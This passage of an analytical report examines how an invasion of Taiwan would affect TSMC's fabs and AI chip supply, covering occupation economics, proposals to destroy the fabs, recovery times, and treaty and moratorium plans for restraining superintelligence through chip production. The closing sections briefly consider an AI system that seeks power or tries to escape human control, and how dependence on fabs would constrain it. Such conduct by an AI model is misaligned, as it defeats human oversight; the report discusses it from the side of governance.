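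Masks and designs would last longest. The fabs hold masks for the chips they already make, so an occupier could keep making Nvidia's processors without Nvidia's consent. China has capable designers too. Patel thinks Huawei could make a better AI chip than Nvidia's Rubin if it had a 3 nm process. He recalls that Huawei's first 7 nm AI chip came out about four months before Nvidia's. But a new 3 nm design would take a year or more, and by then the photoresist would be used up or spoiled.

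### Would the engineers keep working?

According to Domino Theory, TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, once said that if a machine breaks down at one in the morning, Americans fix it the next morning and Taiwanese fix it at two. An invader could force engineers to come to work, but it would be much harder to make them care about a fault in the middle of the night.

Collins and Erickson (2023), in *Silicon Hegemon*, argue that even a little "quiet quitting" could devastate TSMC's output. Yield arithmetic supports this, because slightly less careful work at each of 1,000 steps can ruin most of the chips. Many of TSMC's executives are American citizens or have children who are. The Diplomat (2020) adds that workers with foreign citizenship would be unlikely to stay by choice, and that holding them by force would be politically damaging.

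### Does conquest pay?

Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, found that ruthless invaders could suppress opposition and make industrial societies produce for them. His cases included Germany's occupations in both world wars, Japan's empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. Political scientists have long disagreed about whether a conqueror can profit from a modern economy, and many assumed that nationalist resistance would make occupation a net loss.

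Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, replied that Liberman had studied only countries that an invader had conquered and exploited, which were probably the ones least inclined to resist. The Soviet case, the only one from after 1945, was also the weakest. A 1988 report put the Soviet subsidy to its Eastern European allies at $17 billion a year. Brooks also argued that changes in production had since made conquest less profitable even if nobody resisted. He returned to the subject in a chapter of *Producing Security* (2005).

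Several features of Taiwan's chip industry fit Liberman's account. TSMC's fabs in Taiwan are mostly in a few science parks that soldiers could guard. If China closed the borders, a lithography engineer would have few other places to work. Liberman also argued that technology helps an occupier watch people. Fabs record what each tool does to each wafer, so a manager can often trace bad work to a particular machine and shift.

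Other features of chip-making fit Brooks's argument. He pointed out that machines lose much of their value without the workers trained to run them, and that managers can check physical labour more easily than thought. Even with complete records, a manager may not be able to tell whether an engineer who hasn't found the cause of a low yield is stuck or not trying.

Brooks's other main argument is that a conqueror gains less when production is spread across countries. In his example, a conqueror captures a car transmission factory, but other countries make the engines and body panels. The conqueror has to build new plants for the missing parts, convert old ones or buy the parts abroad. China would have a harder time with a captured fab, because it could not soon build its own EUV machines and ASML would not be free to sell it any.

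Brooks has the stronger case on chip factories. Liberman's evidence makes it plausible that many engineers would keep working under threat. But he deliberately excluded sanctions by outside states from his accounts, and sanctions are the main danger to a captured factory.

### Might the suppliers carry on?

Brooks allows one exception, for a conqueror who captures an important stage of production with few substitutes and can thereby gain leverage over the companies that need it. TSMC fits this description better than almost any other manufacturer.

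Collins and Erickson describe how China might use that leverage without landing troops. In their scenario, set in 2027, the Chinese military holds live-fire exercises around Taiwan for three months but promises not to block shipments to or from the chipmakers. TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion. State-backed Chinese buyers then bid for 51 percent of the company, and Beijing promises to protect traffic to the island if the deal closes.

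Collins and Erickson argue that American allies might keep supplying a Chinese-owned TSMC because their own economies would suffer if TSMC stopped production. They compare this to the West's reluctance to cut off Russian oil after the invasion of Ukraine. The Council on Foreign Relations presumes that the United States would refuse to support fabs that China had seized. That seems likely after an open invasion, when chip production would probably have stopped anyway. After a coerced sale, however, the United States would have to halt a working supply of AI chips to keep them from China. Collins and Erickson think a coerced sale is unlikely to succeed, but it is the most plausible way for China to get TSMC in working order.

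### A tenth of TSMC would still be a lot

After an invasion, China could benefit from the fabs even if it ran them poorly. The large chip designers were on course to sell about 25 million H100-equivalents in 2026, most of them made by TSMC in Taiwan. A tenth of that total would be 2.5 million, compared with the roughly one million that Huawei and Cambricon together planned.

Supplies would also last longer at low output. At a tenth of normal output, a three-month stock would last two and a half years, though some materials, such as photoresist, would spoil before then.

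An occupier could also keep some machines running longer by stripping others for parts. If China captured 140 EUV machines, about half of the world's total, and an essential part lasted six months, running them all would use up the parts in six months. Running only 14 and taking parts from the others could in principle keep those 14 going for five years. In practice, they would run for less time because many different parts wear out and some deteriorate in storage. An occupier who managed all this might get about a year of limited production from the newest lines before the photoresist went bad. It would still need memory to turn the processors into AI chips, and memory is already China's tightest limit.

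TSMC's older lines would be more useful in the long run. Its first 7 nm process doesn't need EUV, and SMIC's engineers already know how to make 7 nm chips with immersion DUV machines. TSMC has also already made at least one Chinese AI processor, the Ascend, whose dies Huawei obtained through front companies. China could supply many of the chemicals and some of the replacement tools. It already has plenty of its own fabs for still older chips.

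China could also study the captured machines. Jared McKinney of the US Air War College argues that EUV machines would help China develop its own chipmaking, according to The National Interest's *In a Cross-Strait Scenario, Taiwan's Semiconductors are Irrelevant*. China's prototype already uses parts from old ASML machines, and its engineers would learn more from a complete machine that had recently been working. But they could not tell from a mirror how Zeiss polished it, and China would still lack the suppliers who make the other parts. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) also stress the limits of this approach in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*.

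Chinese companies already recruit from TSMC, so conquering Taiwan would add less expertise than one might expect. Brazil and Brazil (2025), in *Star Hostage*, looked at profiles on a Chinese networking site and found dozens of former TSMC specialists at Huawei, in fields such as lithography, etching and yield. Others had gone to the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Many seem to have come from TSMC's fabs in mainland China, the most advanced of which started at 16 nm, so they may know little about 3 nm production. The engineers in Taiwan who do know it would be the most valuable to an invader, but many of those still there after an invasion would be people who had already turned down Chinese salaries.

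### Taking chips away from rivals

China could also gain by stopping Taiwan's fabs from supplying the United States, even if they never produced another chip. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, warn that this could tempt Beijing if it believed the United States was about to gain an insurmountable lead in AI.

A simple example shows how much denial could matter. Suppose American designers get 100 units of new compute a year, 90 of them from Taiwan, and China makes 4 of its own:

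| Outcome | New compute for American designers | New compute for China | China's output relative to America's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an invasion | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| Captured fabs make nothing | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Captured fabs make a tenth as much, for China | 10 | 13 | 130% |

Denial alone improves China's relative position tenfold, and capturing the output then roughly triples it. Denial is far easier than capture because China would need no engineers, photoresist or service from ASML. It would not need to occupy the fabs, since a full blockade could stop them. But the figures cover only new chips, and the United States would keep its much larger installed stock.

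Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think political aims will matter most in any decision about Taiwan. They also question whether China's leaders expect AGI soon. If those leaders think the American lead in AI is temporary or unimportant, they have much less reason to risk a war over chips.

### What if Chinese tools improve?

An invasion could also reduce the chip output that China already has. Foreign companies would probably stop servicing machines on the mainland as well as in Taiwan, and China's advanced fabs depend on that service. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026) gives an estimate of 350 advanced ASML machines that would lose parts and service if ASML had to withdraw. China's gain from conquest would therefore be the output of the captured fabs minus whatever its own fabs lost. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) examines whether this kind of dependence could deter a war.

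As China's toolmakers improve, China will have less to lose at home and will be better able to run any fabs it captures, but it will also need Taiwan's fabs less. Those fabs would be most useful to China while its companies can maintain foreign machines but cannot yet build equally good ones. That period may already be starting for immersion DUV, and could end in the 2030s if forecasts for Chinese machines are right. It has probably not begun for EUV, because China has no EUV production machines to practise on.

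The MATCH Act, now before Congress, could affect this timing. If it ended foreign servicing of China's immersion machines, Chinese companies would have to learn to maintain them alone. Their output might fall for several years, but the engineers who learned this maintenance would know how to run many of the older machines in Taiwan.

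## Would destroying Taiwan's fabs settle the competition?

Captured fabs could help China even if it ran them badly, so some American strategists have proposed destroying them if China invades. Some want the threat to deter an invasion, while others mainly want to keep China from using the fabs if deterrence fails. Destroying the fabs would cut off most of the world's supply of new AI chips at once, and each side would have to rely on the chips it already had and the remaining fabs.

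### The "Broken Nest" proposal

The best-known version is *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), an article in the US Army War College's journal. According to Data Center Dynamics, it was the college's most downloaded paper that year. The title refers to a Chinese proverb that no egg can stay whole beneath a broken nest.

McKinney and Harris think China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with naval connections told them that the Chinese military aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. This is one person's account, and China failed to conquer the island in most runs of the 2023 war games by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. But if the analyst's account is roughly right, threatening to defeat an invasion (deterrence by denial) no longer works. McKinney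 and Harris also consider a threat of all-out war with China dangerous and hard to believe.

McKinney and Harris propose deterrence by punishment, in which China could win the war but would regret it. Taiwan and the United States would plan to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded. China made only 6 percent of the chips it used in 2020, so they expect its high-tech industries to stop during the war and suffer for years afterwards. They also propose economic sanctions, preparations for guerrilla resistance, and perhaps a signal that Japan, South Korea and Australia could build nuclear weapons. The United States would also assure Beijing that it had no plans to support Taiwan's formal independence.

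McKinney and Harris admit that none of these punishments would be enough by itself. The threat to destroy the fabs is also hard to make credible. Once China had won, destroying them would impoverish Taiwan's people without freeing the island, so Chinese leaders might expect Taiwan not to follow through. McKinney and Harris suggest an automatic mechanism that would destroy the fabs once an invasion was confirmed. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy the world's most important factories.

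Advocates of threatening to destroy Taiwan's fabs cite Sweden as a precedent. During the Second World War, Sweden threatened to wreck its own iron mines if Germany invaded, and Germany never did. But Sweden was selling Germany the ore, so Germany had something to lose by attacking and little to gain. China cannot buy TSMC's best AI chips, so the same threat gives it less reason for restraint.

### American remarks and Taiwan's objections

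Several American officials have since said similar things. In October 2022 Bloomberg cited an unnamed official who described a White House contingency plan to evacuate TSMC's engineers and destroy its facilities in the worst case. The next month Robert O'Brien, Trump's former national security adviser, said that capturing the fabs would give China more of a monopoly over chips than OPEC has over oil, according to Army Technology's *US Won’t Let China Take Taiwan Chip Makers*. In an interview reported in Semafor's *The U.S. would destroy Taiwan’s chip plants if China invades* (2023), he said that America and its allies would never let the factories fall into Chinese hands. He compared the choice to Britain's 1940 attack on the French fleet, which killed more than 1,000 French sailors after France had surrendered to Germany.

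Elbridge Colby, who became the Pentagon's policy chief in 2025, wrote in 2023 that it would be "insane to let TSMC fall into China's hands untouched" and that the decision was too important to leave to Taiwan. On a panel in May 2023, Congressman Seth Moulton raised the idea of warning China that the United States would blow up TSMC if China invaded Taiwan. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official on the panel, objected that this would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year.

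Taiwan's government rejected the idea of destroying the fabs each time it was raised. Chen Ming-tong, the security chief, who doubted that the fabs would produce chips if captured, denied that there were plans to destroy them and called the idea unnecessary. Chiu Kuo-cheng, then defence minister, later said that his forces would not tolerate anyone bombing facilities in Taiwan, according to Taiwan News.

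Hioe (2023), writing in a Taiwanese magazine, argued that Moulton had helped people who want Taiwan to doubt the United States. Beijing has encouraged that doubt too. In March 2023 China's foreign minister, Qin Gang, asked why the United States claimed to want peace while secretly preparing a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan."

A threat to destroy the fabs can deter China only if China hears it, but Taiwan's voters will hear it too, and some may become less willing to fight alongside an ally that plans to wreck their main industry. A government that only wanted to keep the fabs from China would have no reason to announce its plans.

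### Would the threat add much deterrence?

In a reply to McKinney and Harris, Eric Chan of the US Air Force argued that losing the chip industry would be minor for China compared with its other losses in a war. Cliff (2022) largely agrees in *Broken Nest*, a podcast about the article. He points out that China's exports to the United States and Japan alone are worth more than $600 billion a year, and that this trade would almost certainly stop.

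The threat adds even less deterrence if the fabs would stop anyway. In the earlier example, a war in which China lost chips worth 0.2 units, a tenth of its gain from an uncontested conquest, looked worthwhile if its leaders put the chance of American intervention below 60 percent. If deliberate destruction raised the loss to 0.3 units, the threshold would fall only to about 57 percent. The extra 0.1 is the value of what China could have got from the captured fabs, such as some production on older lines and machines to study.

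Cliff's deeper objection is that McKinney and Harris treat China as a single rational actor weighing gains and losses, when its leaders also want to stay in power. China already trades freely with Taiwan, so he considers the value of formal unification almost entirely symbolic, and an outsider cannot calculate how much a leader would sacrifice for it. If Taiwan seemed about to be lost for good, he thinks China's leaders would accept almost any loss. He thinks the proposal would help a little, as would anything that makes an attack more damaging to China, but he would rely mainly on the ability to defeat an invasion.

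The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argues that Beijing wanted Taiwan before the island made chips and would still want it if it were a poor farming society. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* argues that destroying TSMC during a war would weaken Taiwan's defense, because its missiles need advanced chips. It also argues that a chip embargo would punish China with less damage.

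These objections are convincing on deterrence. They are weaker on denial, since an embargo would stop the newest lines long before the older ones.

### What would the world economy lose?

Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimated that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6 percent of world output. Output would fall by 6.6 percent in the United States, 11 percent in China, 14.7 percent in Japan and 23 percent in South Korea. The economists assumed a 40 percent loss for Taiwan, based on other modern wars.

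Besides the loss of chips, the model assumes that trade between the United States and China stops completely, that American allies and China put 50 percent tariffs on each other's goods, that military action disrupts Asian ports, and that financial markets panic about as badly as they did after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. It leaves out shortages of Chinese minerals and magnets, attacks on the American or Chinese homeland, and the use of nuclear weapons.

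Bloomberg Economics modeled the chip shortage by assuming that a factory's output falls by the same percentage as its chip supply. Losing Taiwan would remove 62 percent of the world's most advanced logic chips and 31 percent of less advanced ones. In the war scenario, China also stops exporting chips, and production outside China falls by 75 percent in advanced electronics and 65 percent in other industries that use chips.

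The blockade scenario gives a better idea of what the fabs alone are worth, because China keeps exporting chips. Production falls by about 60 percent in advanced electronics and 30 percent in industries such as cars. The industries that use chips directly produce almost $6 trillion a year, so the direct loss would be between $1.8 trillion and $3.6 trillion. Flournoy's figure is near the bottom of that range, which doesn't include losses at those industries' suppliers.

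The Institute for Economics and Peace estimates on its website, Vision of Humanity, that a blockade would cost $2.7 trillion, or 2.8 percent of world output in the first year. Its figure of $10 trillion for a full war may not be an independent estimate, since Bloomberg published the same number in 2024. The highest estimate for the United States is an 11 percent fall in output without Taiwan's chips. It comes from a confidential report that the Semiconductor Industry Association commissioned in 2022, according to World Trade Scanner's *Taiwan Chip Risk*.

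| Estimate | What happens | Loss in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | War between the United States and China | $10.6 trillion, 9.6% of world output |
| Vision of Humanity | Chinese blockade | $2.7 trillion, 2.8% of world output |
| Michèle Flournoy, 2023 | Destruction of TSMC | $2 trillion |
| Semiconductor Industry Association, 2022 | Loss of Taiwan's chips | 11% of American output |

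Oddly, the chip association's figure for lost chips is higher than Bloomberg's for an entire war. The two figures probably rest on different assumptions about how easily companies could find other chips or do without them.

These are mostly costs of a war or blockade, which would stop the fabs whether or not anyone destroyed them. Deliberately destroying them would make the shortage last longer. Yearly estimates leave out this extra time, which matters most for computing power.

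### Who would have more computing power?

In his March 2026 interview, Patel estimated that if Taiwan's fabs were destroyed but TSMC's engineers escaped, Intel and Samsung could supply perhaps 10 to 20 GW of new computing power a year, compared with the hundreds of gigawatts he otherwise expected by the end of the decade. China would then have the more self-contained supply chain. Rebuilding elsewhere would take a long time, partly because chipmaking tools contain chips from Taiwan, though lithography machines do not need very advanced chips.

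A more self-contained supply chain is not necessarily larger. In 2026 the world was adding 20 to 30 GW of AI computing capacity, or about 25 million H100-equivalents, which is roughly a million per gigawatt. By that conversion, even 10 GW would be ten times what Huawei and Cambricon together planned to make that year.

But Intel and Samsung could not supply 10 GW immediately. Nvidia and other designers would have to adapt their chips to a different manufacturing process, which takes a year or more, and find packaging outside Taiwan. The memory would have to come from South Korean fabs close to the fighting. In the first year, the world outside China might get very few new AI chips.

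The United States would still have its much larger stock of installed chips, which would matter for much longer if production collapsed. Patel thinks existing capacity "pales in comparison" to what companies are adding, which is true while production keeps growing.

### An illustrative scenario

The numbers in this scenario are illustrative but roughly in proportion to the estimates for 2026. The United States has 100 units of installed compute, and its supply of new chips falls from about 90 units a year to 10. China has 10 units installed and makes 5 a year. We assume for now that no chips wear out, so each country's stock grows by the full amount it adds.

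Suppose Chinese output grows 1.5-fold a year while American output stays flat. China has to make up the initial gap of 90 units plus everything the United States adds in the meantime. It draws level after T years, when

5(1.5^T − 1)/ln 1.5 − 10T = 90

China would catch up with the United States in computing power after about 6.4 years. The gap would widen for the first 1.7 years, because China would still be making fewer chips than the United States. After three years, the United States would have 130 units of computing power and China 39. If advanced AI decided the contest by then, the United States would still have more than three times as much computing power as China, down from ten times at the start.

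If American output instead regrew 1.5-fold a year from the start, it would always be twice China's, and China would never catch up.

The result also depends on China's growth. China would need about ten years to catch up if its output grew 25 percent a year, and a little over four if it doubled each year. If its output stayed flat, it would never catch up, and a war could easily keep output flat by ending foreign service for the machines in Chinese fabs. Wear would help China somewhat. If both sides lost 9 percent of their chips each year, the time to catch up would fall from 6.4 years to 5.8.

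### How long does a new fab take?

VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, argued that American regulation slows fab construction. He used data on 635 fabs that companies built between 1990 and 2020. TrendForce and Chinascope give these averages from the study:

| Place | Days from groundbreaking to production |
|---|---|
| Japan | 584 |
| South Korea | 620 |
| Taiwan | 654 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 |
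| Mainland China | 701 |
| United States | 736 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 |
| World average | 682 |

Fab construction in the United States has slowed, which the overall American average does not show. Fabs there took about 675 days to build in the 1990s and 2000s and 918 days in the 2010s, while Taiwan's average fell to 642. A government could waive permits after losing Taiwan's fabs, which might close part of that gap.

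These averages include many fabs that are smaller and simpler than the ones TSMC now builds. TSMC's first Arizona fab took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production. Its first fab in Japan took a little under three years, but it makes older types of chips. Intel planned to open its Ohio fab in 2025, but that February it postponed the opening to 2030 or 2031. Lack of money and customers caused much of the delay, but neither would be a problem in a severe chip shortage if governments helped to pay.

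How many fabs would America and its allies need? By Patel's count of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, restoring 25 GW a year would take

25 × 55,000 ÷ 12 ≈ 115,000 wafers a month

That is about six fabs, each processing 20,000 wafers a month and making only AI chips. Companies would have to build them at the same time and compete for the same electricians, pipefitters and toolmakers, so the work would probably go more slowly than average.

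EUV machines would be less of an obstacle than they might seem. If South Korea's memory fabs survived, the new fabs would need the machines only for logic chips. On Patel's figures, that means 1.9 machines per gigawatt, or about 47 for 25 GW. ASML could make about 65 in 2026. Replacing every EUV machine in Taiwan would take much longer, because they also make chips for phones and PCs, but AI companies could outbid phone and PC makers.

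A fab also needs hundreds of other tools, and a war in East Asia would probably lengthen toolmakers' already long waits for critical parts.

Rebuilding would then depend heavily on staff, because new fabs without experienced TSMC engineers might struggle as Intel's have. The evacuation plan McKinney and Harris propose would therefore help more with rebuilding than with deterrence. But TSMC has more than 80,000 employees, most of them in Taiwan, and many might refuse to leave their families during an invasion or be unable to get out.

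If enough engineers escaped and governments paid, three to five years seems a reasonable guess for restoring a large share of today's output. Nobody has rebuilt leading-edge production on this scale, so it could take much longer.

### What accidents show about recovery

Fabs have often recovered from accidents much faster than this:

| Accident | Damage | Time to near-normal output |
|---|---|---|
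| TSMC, Taiwan, 2024 | Earthquake of magnitude 7 | About three days |
| Kioxia and Western Digital, Japan, 2019 | Power cut of 13 minutes | About a month |
| Samsung, Texas, 2021 | Power cut in a winter storm | About six weeks |
| Renesas, Japan, 2021 | Fire that damaged about 20 machines | About three months |
| Renesas, Japan, 2011 | Earthquake of magnitude 9 | About six months |
| Asahi Kasei, Japan, 2020 | Fire that burned for three days | The company moved production to other firms' fabs |

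Even a short loss of power can ruin wafers and knock machines out of adjustment, but engineers can usually restart the equipment. The 2011 earthquake damaged a Renesas fab that made chips for much of the car industry, and its customers sent up to 2,500 people a day to help repair it.

In every case except Asahi Kasei's, most of the machines survived. Suppliers and experienced staff were also available, and there was no fighting nearby. These recoveries are therefore a guide to how fabs might recover if a war shut them down without destroying them. If China invaded and then withdrew, Taiwan might restart undamaged fabs within months. Destroyed fabs would take years to replace, so a scorched-earth plan would be especially harmful if the defenders won. An automatic mechanism would increase that risk because it would act before anyone knew how the war would end.

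### Why bombing ball-bearing plants disappointed

In 1943 the Allies tried to cripple German industry by bombing the factories that made a single component, ball bearings. Aircraft, tanks and most other machines need them, and plants around Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's supply. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), which inspected German factories and interrogated officials, describes the campaign in detail.

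On 17 August 1943, 200 American bombers attacked, and 36 did not return. Production in September was 35 percent of its pre-raid level. A second attack in October again did severe damage, but the Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers and did not attack again for four months. Germany put an official in charge who could requisition any workers and materials he needed. Manufacturers spread production over more sites, redesigned equipment to use other types of bearings, and drew on large stocks. The raids had damaged the buildings much more than the machines inside. Output was back at its earlier level by autumn 1944, and the survey found no evidence of a measurable effect on essential war production.

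The economist Mancur Olson explained this in a 1962 article, which VoxEU summarises. Allied planners had assumed that factories needed inputs in fixed proportions, so that losing half of the ball bearings would halve weapons output. But many machines used ball bearings where plain ones would do, so Germany could save the remaining supply for uses that needed it while it moved workers and capital into rebuilding. Olson blamed the planners' models for ruling out substitution from the start.

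Olson applied the same idea to British food in a later book. By 1942 Britain was importing food at half the rate of the war's first months, yet people ate about as many calories. He concluded that whether something is a necessity depends on its use rather than the type of good. Even food has luxury uses in a rich country that people can give up.

Bloomberg Economics assumes that production falls in line with chip supply, which is the kind of assumption Olson criticised. It acknowledges that stockpiles could reduce the losses, but also that some chips from Taiwan may be irreplaceable. It estimates that a war would cost more than 15 percent of world output if all industries that depend on chips stopped completely. Olson's argument makes a complete stop look unlikely, because companies would put scarce chips into their most valuable products and make fewer of the rest.

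But Olson thought substitution worked best in wealthy economies and when an attacker interrupted only part of the supply. His example of failure was German synthetic fuel. In early 1944 the main plants averaged 316,000 tons a month, and by September bombing had reduced this to 17,000. The plants were too large and complex to divide up and move. Workers at Leuna, the largest plant, repeatedly restored partial production, but the bombers returned each time, and the plant averaged only 9 percent of its capacity from the first attack to the end of the war. Germany had no other large source of fuel, and tanks and aircraft stood idle.

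### Are fabs more like ball-bearing plants or fuel plants?

At first, the loss of Taiwan would resemble the loss of Germany's fuel plants. Chipmakers cannot disperse a fab's production among small workshops, and lithography machines are far more delicate than the machine tools at Schweinfurt. Losing Taiwan would also interrupt supply more completely, removing most of the world's new AI chips, whereas the ball-bearing raids hit half of Germany's bearing output.

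AI developers would still have more ways to adapt than a German tank crew without fuel, because installed chips keep working after production stops. Developers could also use their chips more efficiently, serve customers more slowly, or buy 7 nm processors from older fabs. Phone makers could give up advanced wafers at Samsung and Intel to make room for AI chips, but governments might reserve those wafers for weapons, hospitals and telephone networks. The supply of new AI chips would then depend on political priorities as well as the number of surviving fabs.

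The biggest difference is that German workers had to repair their fuel plants within range of Allied bombers, while new fabs in Arizona, Texas or Europe would be far from the fighting unless the war spread to the United States. This makes a lasting collapse in production less likely. Production could instead recover after a damaging interruption, as it did at Schweinfurt.

A recovery would still have to come soon enough. In the illustrative scenario, suppose American output stays at 10 units a year for a while before anything improves. Meanwhile China's output grows 1.5-fold a year from 5 units:

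| Years before American output recovers | Output America then needs to stay ahead, if it also matches China's later growth | When China draws level if American output restarts from 10 and grows 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 10.5 years after the loss |
| 3 | 17 | 7.6 years |
| 4 | 25 | 6.8 years |
| 5 | 38 | 6.5 years |

After four years, the United States would have to restore a little over a quarter of the 90 units a year it had before. That seems possible if most of the six replacement fabs had opened by then. After five years, it would have to restore more than 40 percent.

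Fabs built before a war would also help. If TSMC's Arizona plans were complete, American supply would fall to 30 units a year instead of 10. If supply then stayed flat, China would need 8.3 years to catch up instead of 6.4. Tripling the surviving supply would delay China by less than two years, whereas matching China's growth rate would keep the United States ahead indefinitely. So the toolmakers and engineers who could build more fabs would matter more than the surviving fabs.

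## Could control of chip factories restrain advanced AI?

The bottlenecks that make fabs valuable to rival states could also help restrain advanced AI. Some researchers want governments to use them to stop everyone, including the governments themselves, from building AI too powerful to control. An AI system that tried to escape human control would face the same bottlenecks, because it would need people to make its chips.

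### A treaty that begins at the fab

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, warns that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cause human extinction. Its researchers have written the most detailed proposals for limiting AI through chip production. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states. Members would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the number used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. Anyone with a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep it in a registered data centre open to inspectors.

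Inspectors would also watch the fabs that make logic chips and HBM. They would follow each AI chip through testing, packaging and assembly until a registered data centre installed it. Where they could not do this, production of AI chips would have to stop. Scher and colleagues also suggest monitoring key inputs such as EUV lithography machines. They think this is feasible because few plants do the work, and because an AI chip's large memory and matrix-multiplication circuits make it easy to tell from a phone chip.

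The alternative is to search for secret data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider this less reliable because such sites may be hard to detect and better distributed training methods could let many small sites work as a single large one.

The draft treaty would control exports of chipmaking equipment more strictly than exports of chips, because the equipment provides a longer-lasting supply. Members could normally sell each other AI chips, as long as inspectors tracked them. Equipment for making AI chips would need case-by-case approval, even for a sale within one country. A country that buys a million AI chips with a five-year lifespan has none left working after five years. If it instead buys the tools for a fab that makes a million a year, it has five million running by the fifth year and can keep that many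 for as long as the fab works. Scher and colleagues worry most about a country that joins the treaty, builds up its own supply chain and then withdraws.

For the same reason, the treaty would allow a cap on the world's yearly output of AI chips, set high enough to replace old chips and let the total stock grow modestly. That could still cut output severely. If the world has about 44 million H100-equivalents and they last three to six years, replacing them takes 7 to 15 million a year. The large chip designers were on course to sell about 25 million in 2026.

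The United States and China, at first the only members of the treaty's executive council, would both have to approve equipment sales. China could stop ASML from equipping a new AI fab in Arizona, and the United States could block equipment sales to SMIC. An EUV machine can print phone chips as well as AI chips, so the treaty's effect would depend heavily on how negotiators defined the equipment it covered.

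The draft treaty would also restrict research into better AI chips and better ways of making them. This might well cover China's work on lithography, which would leave China with a small fraction of American output and no permitted way to catch up. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its lead in AI under the treaty, and that neither government is worried enough to sign it.

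Taiwan makes most of the chips but could not easily join a treaty with China. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by its principles, and it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under a three-way arrangement with the United States.

### Stopping production altogether

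A simpler plan, which Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) call a Chip Production Moratorium in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, would pause the production of new AI chips everywhere. Its main advantage is that rivals could check it from outside. A working fab is huge and uses a lot of electricity, so rivals could use satellite images and power data to tell whether it has shut down. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to verifying a shutdown or spotting new fabs under construction. They think inspecting a working fab, for example to check that it makes only approved designs, would take significant further effort.

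In July 2025, they wrote that a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without controls on existing chips, if it came soon enough. At the growth rates Epoch AI estimates, a moratorium now would leave developers worldwide with more than three times as much AI compute as one adopted then.

Scher and colleagues prefer to keep chip factories open under inspection because chips have many uses besides building superintelligence. They accept that this shortens the warning time if a country breaks the treaty. A country with monitored data centres could expel the inspectors and start training at once. If governments had dismantled both the existing chips and the supply chain, the same country might need a decade or more to build the hardware.

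### Concentration as an asset

All these plans depend on there being few fabs to watch. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to exercise that ability. He calls the concentrated supply chain a "governance asset" and recommends export controls on chipmaking equipment to preserve it. He thinks governments should at least limit this equipment to countries likely to accept inspections later. If fabs spread more widely, inspectors would have more sites to visit, and more governments could refuse to let them in.

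Moving chip production out of Taiwan would weaken control over chip factories less than it might seem to. TSMC's fabs in Arizona and Japan add sites to inspect, but they belong to the same company, use ASML's machines and are in countries that already coordinate their export controls. A separate Chinese supply chain would weaken outside control much more, because no foreign government could stop it by withholding parts. If China signed the treaty, however, inspectors could visit its fabs too.

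Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that there is little time to build controls into AI chips, such as meters that count operations or switches that disable a chip without a valid licence. Governments can require these features only while a few cooperative companies make the chips. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the controls and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began now, the process would finish between 2032 and 2034. The AI Futures Project's forecast dates for Chinese lithography machines that can make 7 nm chips begin in 2032, so the controls might be ready just as China stopped needing foreign tools. Ansari also expects countries that import chips to object to hardware that a few producing states could switch off.

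### What control of fabs leaves out

Scher and colleagues argue that tracking only new chips is not enough, even though new chips soon outnumber old ones, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. They calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the banned amount of training. One percent of the world's stock, about 440,000 H100-equivalents, could do it in about 40 minutes if the chips worked together as efficiently. Hidden chips scattered over many sites would be far less efficient, but even at a hundredth of that speed they would need less than three days. A stock of old chips can become insignificant in a race between countries, but it remains a problem for anyone trying to stop a dangerous model from being built at all.

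Better algorithms make this problem worse every year. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. If it falls by a factor a each year, a model that now needs F times the legal limit will fit under the limit after

ln F/ln a years

A model that needs 100 times the limit would fit within it after about four years at the slow rate, or just over one year at the fast rate. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research into better algorithms, as the draft treaty does. Restricting research is harder than inspecting fabs because researchers can work without a factory.

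Controlling chip factories also doesn't help much once someone has trained a dangerous model. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but the finished model can run on a few. The best openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Barnett notes that nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted.

Concentration also makes a war over Taiwan more damaging. Losing the island's fabs would slow AI hardware about as sharply as a moratorium, but without inspections or a ban on dangerous training. Barnett expects a war between the United States and China to rule out talks on restraint and push both sides to develop AI faster for military use. Both could still use the chips they had already installed. Moving some fabs to allied countries would reduce what a war could destroy and make inspection only relatively slightly harder.

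### Would an AI system need the fabs too?

Governments might also face an AI system that pursued power for itself. Such a system could easily copy its software, but it would depend on people to replace its hardware and build more.

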